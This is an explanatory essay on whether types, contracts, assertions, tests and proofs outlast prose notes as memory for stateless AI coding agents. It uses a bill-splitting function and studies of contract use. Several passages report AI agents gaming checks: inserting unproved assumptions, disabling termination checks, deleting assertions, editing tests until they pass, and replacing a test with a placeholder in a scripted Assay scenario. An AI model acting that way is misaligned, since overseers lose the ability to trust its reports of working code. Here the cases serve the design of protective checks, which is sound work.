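# Machine-checkable annotations as durable commitments for stateless AI agents

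## Stateless agents, written notes and checkable annotations

A coding agent is a program that lets a large language model work on software by reading and editing files, running commands and looking at the results. A session is one run of the agent, from an empty start to its end. The model's parameters do not change during a session, so its information about the project is held only in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. That text is lost when the session ends, so the next session may start on the same files with no information about what the last one established, tried or committed to.

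A stateless agent keeps nothing from earlier sessions except what it finds in files or receives at the start of a new one. Programmers have long written down what a piece of code must do. A program can check the code against some of these records, such as types, contracts and tests, and report an error when the two disagree. Comments and progress logs are plain prose that no program checks. The question is which kind of record serves a stateless agent better.

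### What reaches the next session

According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* (2026), each session of Claude Code, its coding agent, begins with a fresh context window. Two kinds of text carry knowledge between sessions. People write CLAUDE.md files, which hold instructions such as build commands and coding standards. The agent writes "auto memory", which consists of notes on what it learned from corrections and debugging. The next session loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of these notes.

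Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found five that keep nothing between runs. Four of these are meant for benchmarks, where each task is independent, but the fifth, OpenHands, is also popular with working developers. Other agents do keep information. Cline and Gemini CLI let the model add rules to a file that later sessions load. Codex CLI runs a background process that extracts memories from past sessions and prunes old ones, and OpenCode saves whole sessions in a database so that a user can resume them. In all of these the model itself doesn't change, and it "remembers" only the text that another program adds to its context.

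A new session can therefore learn from the code and the version history, which is the log that a tool such as Git keeps of every change. It may also have notes, which are records in ordinary language that no program checks, such as comments, progress logs or memory files. An instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, is a note that the agent's software loads at the start of every session. The session may also have checkable annotations, which are statements about the code that a program called a checker can test or prove. The checker reports an error when an annotation is false.

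Agents make little use of version history as memory. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory in agents, describes coding agents that forget a project's conventions between sessions and repeat known mistakes, even though the code's past states are already on record. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, point out that renaming a file or merging several changes into one can lose part of the history, and that an agent's context typically holds only the current files.

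The model receives instruction files every time, but Anthropic describes them as "context, not enforced configuration". If two instructions contradict each other, Claude may follow either. Blocking an action regardless of the model's output requires a hook, a script that Claude Code runs before the action.

### One promise in several forms

Three friends share a restaurant bill of $10.00, or 1,000 cents. Dividing by three and rounding gives 333 cents each, which makes 999, and a cent has vanished. A function (a named piece of program that takes inputs and returns a result) can avoid this by handing the spare cent to one of the friends, so that the shares are 334, 333 and 333. Real libraries face the same problem: the documentation of Money, a library for the programming language PHP, has an example in which $8.00 splits three ways into $2.67, $2.67 and $2.66. In the language Python the function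 could look like this, with its promise written several times over:

```python
# The shares always sum to the total.
def split_bill(total: int, people: int) -> list[int]:
    assert total >= 0 and people >= 1
    share, spare = divmod(total, people)
    shares = [share + 1] * spare + [share] * (people - spare)
    assert sum(shares) == total
    return shares

def test_split_bill():
    assert split_bill(1000, 3) == [334, 333, 333]
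```

The line that begins with `#` is a comment, and so a note, which Python ignores. If a later session rewrites the function so that it loses a cent, the comment remains but triggers no error.

The second line contains types. A type describes which values are allowed, so `int` means a whole number and `list[int]` means a list of whole numbers. A type checker reads the types without running the program and reports an error if other code passes in 10.00 dollars as a decimal fraction. It would accept shares of 1, 1 and 1, which are whole numbers. A reassuring type name adds no guarantee by itself. AI Engineer's *Software Engineering Fundamentals* gives the example of a type called SanitizedString, which is ordinary text unless some operation sanitizes it or checks that it is sanitized.

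The two lines inside the function that start with `assert` are assertions, conditions that the program checks when it reaches them. If one is false, the program stops with an error. Here the assertions also state a contract. A contract consists of preconditions, which callers must ensure (the total is not negative and there is at least one person), and postconditions, which the function then guarantees (the shares sum to the total). It can also include invariants, conditions that must always hold. If the program kept a running tab, with a total and a list of shares, an invariant would require the shares to sum to the total after each drink is added.

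The last two lines are a test. A test runner calls the function on chosen inputs and compares the result with the expected one.

A specification file is a separate file that states required behaviour. Agarwal and colleagues collected 470,795 of them from 73,030 public code repositories. Nearly all of the files date from 2025 or later, when developers began to write them for agents to work from. They are typically written in Markdown, a light format for ordinary text. A Markdown line reading "the shares must sum to the total" is only a note. The same requirement becomes checkable if the file holds a table of totals, head counts and expected shares, and a test runner reads the table. Documentation can be made checkable too. *Groovy 6 for humans and AI agents* (King, 2026) describes how the Groovy programming language project extracts examples from its documentation and runs them as tests, so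 that an example that stops being true causes a failure.

Finally there is the machine-checked proof. Write *T* for the total and *n* for the number of people. Division gives a share *q* and a remainder *r*, with *T* = *nq* + *r* and *r* smaller than *n*. The function charges *r* people *q* + 1 cents and the other *n* − *r* people *q* cents, so the shares sum to

*r*(*q* + 1) + (*n* − *r*)*q* = *nq* + *r* = *T*.

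For the restaurant bill, *q* is 333 and *r* is 1. Once someone has written an argument like this in a formal language and tied it to the code, a proof checker verifies it step by step, and the proof covers every bill rather than only the one in the test.

### Facts and promises

A record can state a fact about the current code or a promise that later changes must keep. In `split_bill`, "the function returns the larger share first" is a fact. "The shares sum to the total" is also a fact, but anyone who uses the function to charge customers will want it to be a promise.

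The code alone does not show which is which, and a careless check can confuse them. The test above requires exactly 334, 333 and 333, in that order. If a later session decides that whoever booked the table should pay the extra cent, and that person happens to come last, the test fails, although nobody promised that the first person would pay more. A test that required only a sum of 1,000 would still pass. Who gets the odd unit matters to people who build such software. Zarpay's *Splitting and allocation*, the documentation of a library for exact amounts, shows ten units splitting into three parts of three with an explicit remainder of one. It states that the parts and remainder must add up to the original, and that the library does not give the remainder to the first recipients because that "hides a business decision".

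When the record and the code disagree, a stale fact needs correcting in the record, while a broken promise usually needs correcting in the code. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a specification under which a user's login expires after 30 minutes. If an agent implements 60, the code is wrong. If someone later decides on 60 but doesn't update the specification, the specification is stale. A check can detect the mismatch in both cases but can't determine whether to change the code or the specification, so an agent starting a session without memory has to know which case it is dealing with.

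A promise becomes a durable commitment when it has a check that fails in any later session that breaks the promise. An anchor is a weaker device. It stores a fingerprint, such as a hash, of the content against which someone once checked a claim. When the content changes, the fingerprint no longer matches, and the claim needs to be rechecked. One toolmaker whom Agarwal and colleagues interviewed uses hashed contracts to bind specifications to code.

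### Meyer's contracts and Sabarese's argument

The idea that code should state its own obligations is much older than coding agents. Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, explains it with a courier in Paris. The client hands over a package of no more than 5 kilograms and pays 100 francs, and the courier delivers it within four hours. Each side's obligation is the other's benefit, and a courier who receives a package over the limit owes nothing. In Meyer's scheme for software, a broken precondition is a bug in the caller and a broken postcondition is a bug in the function. Eiffel, a programming language built around this idea, makes the contract part of the function's text. A tool extracts it as documentation, so nobody has to maintain a separate manual. The program can also check contracts as it runs, but by default Eiffel monitored only preconditions, so the promise about the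 bill, a postcondition, would have gone unchecked.

In *The Missing Axiom for Stateless Agents*, Jeffrey Sabarese argues that Meyer's theory rests on an unstated premise, that human colleagues bring memory to the code. The post belongs to a series, *Contract-Style-Comments for the AI Coding Agent*, which Sabarese published in May 2026 under the name ajaxStardust. Human colleagues were at yesterday's meeting and vaguely remember being warned never to change a certain sort order, so a contract between them can be terse because it only fills gaps. An agent has no such memory, and if nobody wrote an invariant down, it will make a change that compiles and runs but silently breaks something that took three debugging sessions to understand. Sabarese concludes that for stateless agents the contract must "itself be the memory" and include the reason for each rule and the consequence of breaking it.

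This reading of Meyer is only partly fair. Meyer was writing about reusable components that might be used in thousands of applications by programmers who would never meet the component's author. The 1992 article also has a "No Hidden Clauses" rule, under which the client has no obligations beyond those spelled out in the contract. Sabarese adds the demand for reasons and consequences, and observes that every session of an agent is in the same position as those programmers.

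Sabarese's contracts, however, are structured comments. The main example, placed above a function that searches a shop's products, lists preconditions, postconditions (at most ten items, sorted by a stated formula, in under 100 milliseconds) and invariants such as a ban on changing the sort order without updating the display. No checker uses any of it, and assertions and tests are separate, later steps. Sabarese also proposes a project-wide file, CONTRACT.md, and calls it machine-readable, in the sense that a language model can read it like any other prose. Like other notes, these contracts can go stale. They have fields for the date of the last review and the conditions that should trigger a new one, but these work only if somebody honours them. The evidence that the contracts help consists of testimonials, several of them written by the language models themselves.

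King writes that an agent "arrives fresh on every task" and benefits from declarations that let it learn what a function does without reading the function's body. But the agent still has to verify a comment that describes the function, and an agent that trusts a false comment does worse than one that reads the code. The agent can therefore skip the body only when a checker enforces the declaration. Together, these arguments lead to the claim under examination, that types, contracts, assertions, tests and checked specification files carry facts and promises between an agent's sessions better than notes in ordinary language do.

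### The case for prose

A check records what must hold but not why. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) describes a stateless agent that maintains a structured research record. Reading the record at the start of a session tells the agent what it contains, but not why it has its current structure or which observations an earlier session deliberately set aside. The paper's remedy is a prose log of decisions and the reasons for them, with a few lines per session. `split_bill` has the same gap. Suppose an earlier session gave the spare cent to whoever ordered most, found that this made the receipts confusing, and reverted the change. No assertion about sums can record that history, and without it the next session may well try the same thing again. Doubts are just as hard to express in a check that either passes or fails.

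Meyer conceded part of this in an interview that Venners published as *Design by Contract* (2003). He said that some properties, such as whether a person at the screen sees red, lie outside what a program can express, and that programmers still wrote some of the more ambitious contracts as comments. Limits on running time, like the 100 milliseconds in Sabarese's example, were then a research topic.

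Prose can record reasons, but Agarwal and colleagues found that most archived change records in their sample were drafted by agents and described what had changed without explaining why.

Another objection to both notes and checks is that a capable agent may not need a record of the facts, because it can work them out again. Leaving facts unrecorded also avoids the risk of the record going stale. *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) calls code the de facto truth of a system, since requirements documents drift away from it. Claude Code has a command that analyses a project and drafts a CLAUDE.md with the build commands, test instructions and conventions it discovers. Anthropic advises users to add by hand what Claude would not discover on its own.

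King's answer is that checked declarations reduce how much code has to be read. To learn from the code that one line of a bank-account example leaves the balance alone, a reader has to follow a chain of calls six levels deep, about 460 tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), and the chain is still not finished. A checked declaration gives the same information in about a dozen tokens. If each function calls *k* others and the reader follows them *d* levels down, the number of function bodies to read grows as *k* to the power *d*. However, the declarations roughly triple the length of the example class, from 74 tokens to 229. King belongs to the committee that manages the Groovy project and was presenting its new release, and the figures are token counts from one small example, which don't measure whether agents make fewer mistakes. O'Reilly's *The Right Amount of Spec for Agentic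 Development* warns that current models become less reliable as their input grows, so more specification is not always safer.

The objection is much stronger for facts than for promises. An agent that reads `split_bill` can work out that the shares sum to the total, but not that the accounting department depends on this.

### Three meanings of "better"

"Better" can mean that the record stays true. The comment above `split_bill` stays the same even if a change to the code beneath makes it false, while the test fails if the shares for a $10.00 bill change. Whether a record stays true in this sense depends only on the record and its checker, so evidence from human-written software is as relevant as evidence from agents.

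It can also mean that the agent acts on the record. An agent may never open the file, or may read a warning and misjudge whether it applies. When a test fails, the agent may edit the test until it passes instead of repairing the function. A record can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other, as when every session obeys a note that is out of date.

Or it can mean that the work improves enough to justify the extra time and tokens, with fewer wrong bills reaching customers. This is what developers care about, and it is the hardest to show. Most of the practitioners in the study by Agarwal and colleagues thought that specifications made their agents more reliable, but they could not separate this effect from that of newer models. One team found that specification-driven work used two to three times as many tokens as direct prompting and took about twice as long, but could not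 prove that the code was any better.

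## What a checker can guarantee in principle

A session without memory can build on earlier work only if it can rely on statements about the code without redoing the reasoning behind them. The logic for this goes back to 1969, when Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, gave rules for proving what a program does. The central notation, which programmers now call a Hoare triple, has this modern form:

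{*P*} *S* {*Q*}

*P* is a precondition, *S* is a piece of code and *Q* is a postcondition. The triple means that if *P* is true when *S* starts, and *S* finishes, then *Q* is true at the end. For `split_bill`, *P* and *Q* are the two halves of its contract, and *S* is the function body.

### Relying on code without reading it

Hoare's worked example is division by repeated subtraction, the job that `split_bill` leaves to Python's `divmod`. To divide *x* by *y*, the routine starts with a remainder *r* equal to *x* and a quotient *q* of zero. As long as *r* is at least *y*, it subtracts *y* from *r* and adds 1 to *q*. For the restaurant bill, *r* goes from 1,000 to 997 to 994 and so on, until it reaches 1 and *q* is 333. The proof rests on an equation that is true at the start and stays true after every round:

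*x* = *r* + *yq*

The equation *x* = *r* + *yq* holds at the start, when *r* is *x* and *q* is 0. Each round replaces *r* with *r* − *y* and *q* with *q* + 1. Since (*r* − *y*) + *y*(*q* + 1) = *r* + *yq*, the right-hand side does not change, so the equation still holds after the last round, when *r* is smaller than *y*. Hoare's formal version of this argument takes twelve lines.

Hoare pointed out that the assertions proved about the routine can serve as a lemma in the proof of any program that calls it, and that anyone may later replace the routine with another that meets the same criterion. The caller can rely on *Q* without reading *S* or knowing who wrote it. This suits a stateless agent because the author is often an earlier session that nobody can ask about the code.

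Some verifiers enforce this separation. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (Faria, Trigo and colleagues, 2026) uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. When Dafny checks the paper's test code, it uses the contract of the function under test and ignores the body. In one example, a function searches the sorted list 1, 4, 4, 6 for the number 4. The contract guarantees only that the function returns a position where the number occurs, which could be either of the two in the middle. The current code always returns the second, but Dafny rejects a test that depends on this because the contract doesn't guarantee it.

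Callers need to know the precondition too. *Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a function, adapted from an AI-generated project called VibeOS, that reads four bytes of memory without checking that four bytes are available. Every existing caller checks the length first, so nothing goes wrong, but the requirement isn't written down. A new session that adds another caller could learn of it only by noticing what the existing callers have in common. The paper's tool has a language model propose the missing precondition and a solver test it. The tool can then check each caller against the contract instead of the function's body.

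Because the definition of the triple includes the words "and *S* finishes", a triple can be true of a program that runs forever. If zero people share the bill, for example, Hoare's routine subtracts zero from 1,000 forever, and the triple is still true. Proving that a program finishes takes a separate argument that some quantity keeps shrinking and cannot shrink forever. Groovy's contract annotations include one called Decreases for stating such a quantity. In the division routine, it would be the remainder, provided that *y* is at least 1.

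### Checking a proof from an untrusted source

A proof is only useful to a later session if that session can check it with little computation. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) addresses a similar problem, in which a computer receives a program from a stranger and must decide whether to run it. A digital signature shows who wrote the program, but Necula objected that even trusted people make errors. In the proposed scheme, the receiver first publishes a safety policy, such as a rule that programs may read only certain parts of memory. The producer supplies the program with a proof that it obeys the policy. The receiver then derives a logical formula from the program and the policy, and checks that the proof establishes exactly that formula. If it does, the program can run without further safety checks.

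The receiver still has to trust the policy and the software that derives the formula and checks the proof. This software can be small. Necula estimated that a simple implementation of the proof-checking rules takes a couple of pages of code. The receiver does not have to trust the producer. If someone tampers with the program or the proof, either the check fails or the altered program still obeys the policy.

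In a project maintained by agents, an earlier session is the producer and a later one is the receiver. The earlier session may take hours to find a proof, but the later one can check it without having to judge how careful the earlier one was.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled it within about a day, and that several independent checkers accepted it. Nobody could have read 17 million lines in that time, but people did have to read the statement of the theorem, because the same checkers would have accepted a flawless proof of a slightly different statement. The statement came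 from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it. The communities copied it into a separate file and used two tools to confirm that the proof established exactly that statement.

In both examples, one party states the promise and another has to fulfil it. Necula's receiver writes the policy, and the statement of the Riemann hypothesis came from Mathlib. A coding agent, however, often writes the function, its contract and its tests in one session. A checker can then show the next session that the three agree with each other, which is weaker than showing that they agree with what somebody asked for.

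### What each form checks

Proofs require annotations in addition to code. The 110 programs in the study by Faria and colleagues contain 2,505 lines of code and needed another 1,211 lines of annotations. Language models can now do much of this writing. A combination of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 produced annotations that Dafny accepted for 98.2% of the programs. But the programs were exercises averaging about 23 lines of code, and most software relies on checks that take less work.

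| Form | What it checks | When | For which inputs | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type | What kind of value goes in and comes out | Before the program runs | All | Wrong values of the right kind, such as shares of 1, 1 and 1 |
| Runtime assertion | A condition at one point in the program | Each time the program reaches that point | Those that occur in use | Errors on inputs that have not occurred yet |
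| Test | The result of a particular call | When a test runner runs it | Those chosen by the test's author | Errors on all other inputs |
| Proof | That the code meets its specification | When a proof checker runs, usually before release | All that satisfy the precondition | Anything missing from the specification, and faults in the compiler or hardware |
| Anchor | Whether the content is the same as when someone checked a claim | When a tool compares the fingerprints | None, since it does not run the code | Claims that were false from the start, and changes outside the fingerprinted content |
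| Note | Nothing | Never | None | Everything |

The "when" column matters because none of these forms has any effect unless a program runs the check, and a project can switch checks off. Python, for example, skips every `assert` when run with the `-O` option.

An anchor detects changes but does not check whether a comment is true. If a session only reformats `split_bill`, the fingerprint changes even though the comment above the function is still true. If the comment was wrong when somebody anchored it, the fingerprint keeps matching until the code changes. *EA-Graph* (Hsu, Chi and Everett, 2026) adds the label "unprovable" for claims whose changed content is not available for rechecking.

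It also matters which content the fingerprint covers. If `split_bill` called a rounding function in another file, a change to that file could make the bill wrong without changing `split_bill` itself. In *Assay*, Tiwari, Vass and Singh (2026) describe a tool that ties each claim about a module, such as "the tests pass", to a hash of the module and all its direct and indirect dependencies. They simulated random edits to four modules at a time in five public code repositories. Hashing only the module named in the claim missed between 23% and 68% of the claims that needed rechecking. Hashing the whole repository missed none, but every edit made every claim stale. When the hash covered the module and its dependencies, between 8% and 82% of claims needed rechecking, depending on how the repository was built.

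These figures hold only if the tool's map of dependencies is correct. For most languages, the tool builds the map by searching the text for import statements, so it can miss a dependency that arises only when the program runs.

### Four later edits

Suppose that four later sessions each make one change to `split_bill`. The test and the assertions stay as they were, except where the edit itself changes an assertion. An anchor on the function reports all four edits alike, and the comment above the function triggers nothing in any of them. The other forms differ:

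| Edit | Type | Assertion on the sum | Test | Proof of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round every share down | Passes | Fails if there is a remainder | Fails | Fails |
| Switch to floating-point numbers | Fails | Passes for this bill | Fails | No longer applies |
| Give the extra cent to the last person | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes once someone redoes it |
| Loosen the assertion to allow an error of one cent | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes, but callers that need the exact sum fail |

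Rounding every share down gives 333 three times, or 999 in total. The shares are still whole numbers, so the type checker accepts them. The test fails as soon as it is run. The assertion fails only when a bill leaves a remainder, so a $9.00 bill for three people would raise no error. The proof fails whatever bills the restaurant has had, because the shares now sum to *nq*, which equals *T* only if *r* is zero.

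With floating-point numbers, the computer's usual approximation of decimal fractions, each friend owes 333.33… cents. The function's declared return type is a whole number, so the type checker reports an error. The assertion passes because the computer rounds the sum of the three approximate shares to exactly 1,000. For some other bills the sum is off by a tiny fraction of a cent and the assertion fails. Nobody can pay a third of a cent, so whole cents were also part of the promise, and for this bill only the type and the test checked for them. If the session also changes the declared type to fractions, the type error disappears unless another part of the program requires whole numbers.

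The old proof covered only whole numbers, so it no longer applies. A new proof about ideal real numbers would be easy, since three thirds of a bill make a whole bill, but computers don't calculate with ideal real numbers. Hoare listed real arithmetic among the areas his 1969 rules did not cover, and warned that a proved property holds only on a machine whose arithmetic satisfies the axioms used in the proof.

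If an edit gives the extra cent to the last person, the test fails even though the edit breaks no promise. A contract can avoid this by deliberately leaving the choice open. In *A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping* (1994), Liskov and Wing give the example of a "bag", a collection with an operation that removes an unspecified element. A stack, which always removes the newest element, and a queue, which always removes the oldest, both fit that description, so a program written for bags works with either.

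The last edit replaces `sum(shares) == total` with a condition that lets the sum be off by one cent. The code still returns 334, 333 and 333, so everything passes. If the next session rounds the shares down, the sum is 999, the loosened assertion accepts it, and only the test detects the missing cent. A verifier that checks callers against contracts would have reported an error earlier, at any caller whose proof needs the exact sum. The comment is also useful in this case, because it still reads "The shares always sum to the total", and an attentive reader could notice that it no longer matches the assertion.

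### Which changes keep a promise

The trouble with the loosened assertion follows from a general rule. Liskov and Wing asked when an object of one type can replace an object of another, as a stack can replace a bag. They require that anything provable about objects of the original type also be true of the substitute. For a single operation, this means the substitute must accept every call the original accepted, and its result must satisfy everything the original guaranteed.

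Liskov and Wing were writing about types that exist side by side, but the same reasoning applies to an old and a new version of a function. Write ⇒ for "implies". A new version is safe for existing callers if

*P*(old) ⇒ *P*(new) and *Q*(new) ⇒ *Q*(old).

So an edit may weaken the precondition and strengthen the postcondition. This follows from two rules in Hoare's paper. If the new version satisfies its own triple, it also satisfies any triple with a stronger precondition or a weaker postcondition, including the old contract.

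`split_bill` allows a safe edit in each direction. A session could drop the requirement that the total be at least zero, so that the function also divides refunds. In Python, the existing code splits −1,000 cents three ways into −333, −333 and −334, so it doesn't need to change. A session could also add the promise that no two shares differ by more than a cent, which is already true. The reverse edits break callers. If the function required at least two people, a customer dining alone would cause an error. Allowing the sum to be one cent off breaks the second condition, because shares that add up to 999 cents for a 1,000-cent bill satisfy the new postcondition but not the old one.

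The advice about preconditions has an exception, which Liskov and Wing illustrate with a window on a screen. The original window can move only up and to the right, because its move operation has a precondition that rules out other directions. A new kind of window drops the precondition and can move anywhere. Every old call still works, but another part of the program may have relied on windows never moving down or left. Refunds could cause the same problem on a running tab shared by several parts of a program if one part assumed that the tab only grows. Liskov and Wing propose writing such properties into the specification as explicit constraints that every substitute must also satisfy.

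### Who may edit the promise

The substitution rule only helps if something compares the new contract with the old one. Ordinary test runners and assertions don't, because they check the code only against the current contract. A session that can edit both the code and the contract can make any failure disappear. A durable commitment therefore depends on who is allowed to change the check.

Faria and colleagues had to add safeguards because models made the verifier accept programs by inserting unproved assumptions, switching off the check that a program finishes, or removing assertions from the tests.

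Tiwari and colleagues built one such protection into *Assay*, a tool that uses no language model to decide whether a change may join the main version of a project. One of its checks compares the number of tests that ran with the number in earlier evidence. In one scripted scenario, an agent breaks the code, replaces the test that would catch the error with a placeholder, and records a genuine run in which everything passes. A reviewer approves the change without looking at it. The tool still blocks it because fewer tests ran than before and no person had approved the reduction. The tool blocked all nine scripted forms of cheating and let three honest changes through, though the same people designed the checks and the cheating.

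Counting tests would not catch the edit that allows a one-cent error, because the number of tests stays the same. Tiwari and colleagues suggest tracking each test by its identity as a next step, but that would not catch a test that is weakened without being renamed. They also sign every entry in their evidence record, and note that an agent that can read the signing key can forge the record.

A simpler protection is to keep the contract or the test in a file that agents cannot change without a person's approval. But when the restaurant decides that whoever booked the table should pay the extra cent, someone with the authority to change the test has to be available. Otherwise, the agent must still pass a check that enforces something nobody promised.

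### How quickly unchecked records go stale

Without checking, false notes could accumulate over a long project. Suppose each session has a 3% chance of making a particular note false, and nobody ever corrects it. After 20 sessions, the chance that the note is still true is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%, which leaves a 46% chance that it is false. A project with 20 such notes would then have about nine false ones on average.

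Now suppose that a checker guards the same statement and catches 90% of the changes that would make it false, and that the session repairs each one at once. The chance of an undetected error falls to 0.3% per session. After 20 sessions it is 1 − 0.997²⁰, or about 6%. After 100 sessions the figures are 95% for the note and 26% for the checked statement. In general, with a chance *p* per session of a falsifying change, a share *c* that the checker catches and *n* sessions, the probability of an undetected false statement is

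1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *c*))ⁿ.

The 3% and 90% figures are invented, and the model leaves out a good deal. Some sessions correct the notes they read. Others reorganise the code and make a dozen notes false at once, so errors come in clusters. A false note does no harm until somebody acts on it. A check that fails without good reason, as with the extra cent, wastes time that the formula doesn't include.

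The model also gives every change the same chance of being caught, but a check misses the same kinds of change every time. A type checker would miss the rounded-down shares in each of 20 sessions, so running it more often would not help.

Finally, the model assumes that the check survives. If each session also has a 1% chance of permanently disabling the check, the probability of an undetected error after 20 sessions rises from about 6% to about 10%. This is still far below 46%, but the advantage shrinks as the project goes on, because a disabled check is no better than a note.

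### What no checker covers

A check can enforce only what its author wrote, even if it always runs and nobody can edit it. The promise that the shares sum to the total allows a split of 1,000, 0 and 0, in which the first friend pays for everyone. Hoare made the same point about the division example, calling the property he proved "necessary (but not sufficient)" for correctness. A weak contract also limits what a caller can prove from it, so the next session has to go back to reading the code.

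Letting an agent write the contract from the code does not solve this. Sun and colleagues warn that a contract inferred from a function's body alone can mistake an error for intended behaviour. An agent that first sees `split_bill` when the code already rounds the shares down might write that their sum may fall a few cents short, and a checker would confirm it. Their tool therefore also looks at how callers use the result.

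A specification can also be vacuous, which means that any code satisfies it. If a precondition mistakenly requires both at least one person and fewer than one, no call can meet it, and the triple is true for any function. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) defines this precisely. A contract consists of a set *A* of behaviours it assumes of the surroundings and a set *G* of behaviours it guarantees. A component satisfies the contract if each of its possible behaviours is in *G* or outside *A*. If *A* is empty, every behaviour is outside it, so every component passes. The paper's system tests contracts for this defect. Sun and colleagues similarly treat a successful run as inconclusive if it checked no conditions.

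Another limit is that no checker can settle every triple. A version of `split_bill` could first run some other program and then lose a cent if that program finishes. Its triple would be true exactly when the other program runs forever. A checker that could settle every such case could tell whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that. Real checkers therefore leave some questions undecided or need help. The checker that Sun and colleagues use examines program runs only up to a chosen length and can report that it reached no verdict. In the study by Faria and colleagues, 56% of the programs needed extra hints before Dafny could verify them. This limit doesn't rule out a proof about a particular function such as `split_bill`, but someone has to find the proof before the checker can check it.

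A checker also cannot guarantee facts about the outside world, though for a different reason. If the function added sales tax at 8% and a test expected 8%, the test would still pass after the law changed the rate to 9%. A test can fetch the current rate from a tax authority's website, but the result is good only for the moment the test ran.

Finally, a checker can't capture the reasons for a requirement. Hoare expected that a proof would help to explain "not only what is happening but why", and the proof for `split_bill` does explain why the shares sum to the total, because the spare cents go to exactly *r* people. But it doesn't explain why the restaurant wants whole cents, so that reason belongs in a note.

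## Contracts, types and comments in software written by people

The model of stale records used made-up numbers: a 3% chance per session that a change makes a note false, and a checker that catches 90% of such changes. People have maintained contracts and comments for decades, and the version histories of their projects could provide real figures. None of the studies described here measures both rates in the same projects. They cover contracts, assertions, types and comments separately, and many report only correlations.

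### How contracts age

*Contracts in Practice* (Estler, Furia and colleagues, 2012) followed the contracts in 21 open-source projects written in Eiffel, C# and Java through about 7,700 revisions. The longest history, for Eiffel's standard library EiffelBase, covered more than 19 years. In two thirds of the projects, on average, a third or more of the functions had a precondition or postcondition. That share stayed fairly steady as the projects grew, except during major redesigns.

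To compare contracts with code, the study counted the revisions in which a function's body changed together with its contract, and the revisions in which a body changed but its contract did not. Changes to the body alone were more common in all 21 projects. If each project were a coin toss, the chance of 21 identical results would be

2 × (½)²¹ ≈ 0.00000095,

or about one in a million. Part of the difference is automatic, because a function without a contract has none to change. When Estler and colleagues left such functions out, the difference was smaller, but chance alone would still produce it only about 0.5% of the time.

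A low rate of change can mean that a contract is still correct or that nobody is maintaining it. The shares of a bill should sum to the total no matter how `split_bill` is rewritten, so a good contract for that function would rarely need editing. But a neglected comment also changes less often than the code it describes. Estler and colleagues argue that contracts are different because developers run them during debugging and testing, so a serious mismatch with the code soon causes an error. They did not measure this, and it holds only where the checks are switched on. Dietrich, Pearce and colleagues note in *Contracts in the Wild* that Java's built-in assertions are off by default.

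Contracts may also last because they specify little. Between 80% and 96% of preconditions in the C# projects, and between 88% and 100% in the Java projects, included a check that some value was not missing. A contract for `split_bill` with only this check would require the caller to supply a total. Hardly any edit would break it, but it would not catch the missing cent.

When preconditions did change, they gained conditions somewhat more often than they lost them. Adding conditions is unsafe under Liskov and Wing's rule because a call that used to be valid may now fail. Dietrich and colleagues examined 6,934 versions of 176 popular Java projects and also found new versions whose contracts had changed in ways that could break existing callers. These projects used contracts less than the researchers had expected, but those that used them continued to do so and added more as they grew.

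Polikarpova, Furia and colleagues (2012), in *What Good Are Strong Specifications?*, provide some direct evidence on whether old contracts are correct. They ran millions of random calls against 21 classes of EiffelBase (a class bundles data with the functions that work on it) and found 15 errors in the contracts themselves, or about 1.5 per 100 public functions (1,033 in total). Programmers had been using the library for more than 20 years, so a wrong contract can evidently survive for a long time if nobody runs the case that exposes it.

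The projects that Estler and colleagues chose all used contracts, and several of their developers advocated formal specification. In *Assert Use in GitHub Projects*, Casalnuovo, Devanbu and colleagues studied 69 popular C and C++ projects, including Linux and Git, that had no such commitment to contracts or formal specification. Developers later deleted or modified about 65% of the assertions they had added. Some of these assertions were presumably deleted with the surrounding code, and others may have needed correction, so the figure does not measure how often developers abandoned checks that still applied. Even so, the assertions were much less stable than the contracts in Estler's 21 projects, which makes the earlier model's assumed 1% chance of losing a check per session look less pessimistic.

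### What contracts and assertions catch

Polikarpova and colleagues also ran an experiment that avoids most of the problems of correlational studies. They replaced the ordinary contracts in the same 21 classes with much stronger ones, left the code unchanged, and tested both versions with the same tool for 840 hours each.

One of the functions inserts a list into another list at a cursor. If the list b-a-r-t has its cursor on the r, inserting o-n-e gives b-a-r-o-n-e-t. The original postcondition required the new length to be the sum of the two old lengths and the cursor to stay where it was. But the function had a bug when the cursor was before the first element: inserting u-n into f-o-l-d gave f-u-n-o-l-d instead of u-n-f-o-l-d. Both results have six letters, so the original contract accepted the wrong one.

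The stronger contract describes the whole result. Write *s* for the old list, *t* for the inserted list and *i* for the position of the cursor. The new list must then be

(first *i* elements of *s*) + *t* + (remaining elements of *s*).

When the cursor is before the list, *i* is 0, the first part is empty, and *t* has to come first. The testing tool found the bug without help.

Overall, the tests exposed 48 real faults in the code with the ordinary contracts and 103 with the strong ones. The ordinary contracts could not have revealed 62 of the faults. The library's maintainers confirmed 107 of the 110 distinct faults. Writing and adjusting the stronger contracts took one person about five weeks, and the contracts grew from 0.20 to 0.46 tokens per token of code.

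Because the code and the testing tool were the same, the difference must come almost entirely from the contracts. The researchers also tightened the preconditions of twelve functions, which hid a few faults. They measured how many existing bugs the contracts helped to find, but did not track whether later changes to the library broke fewer things.

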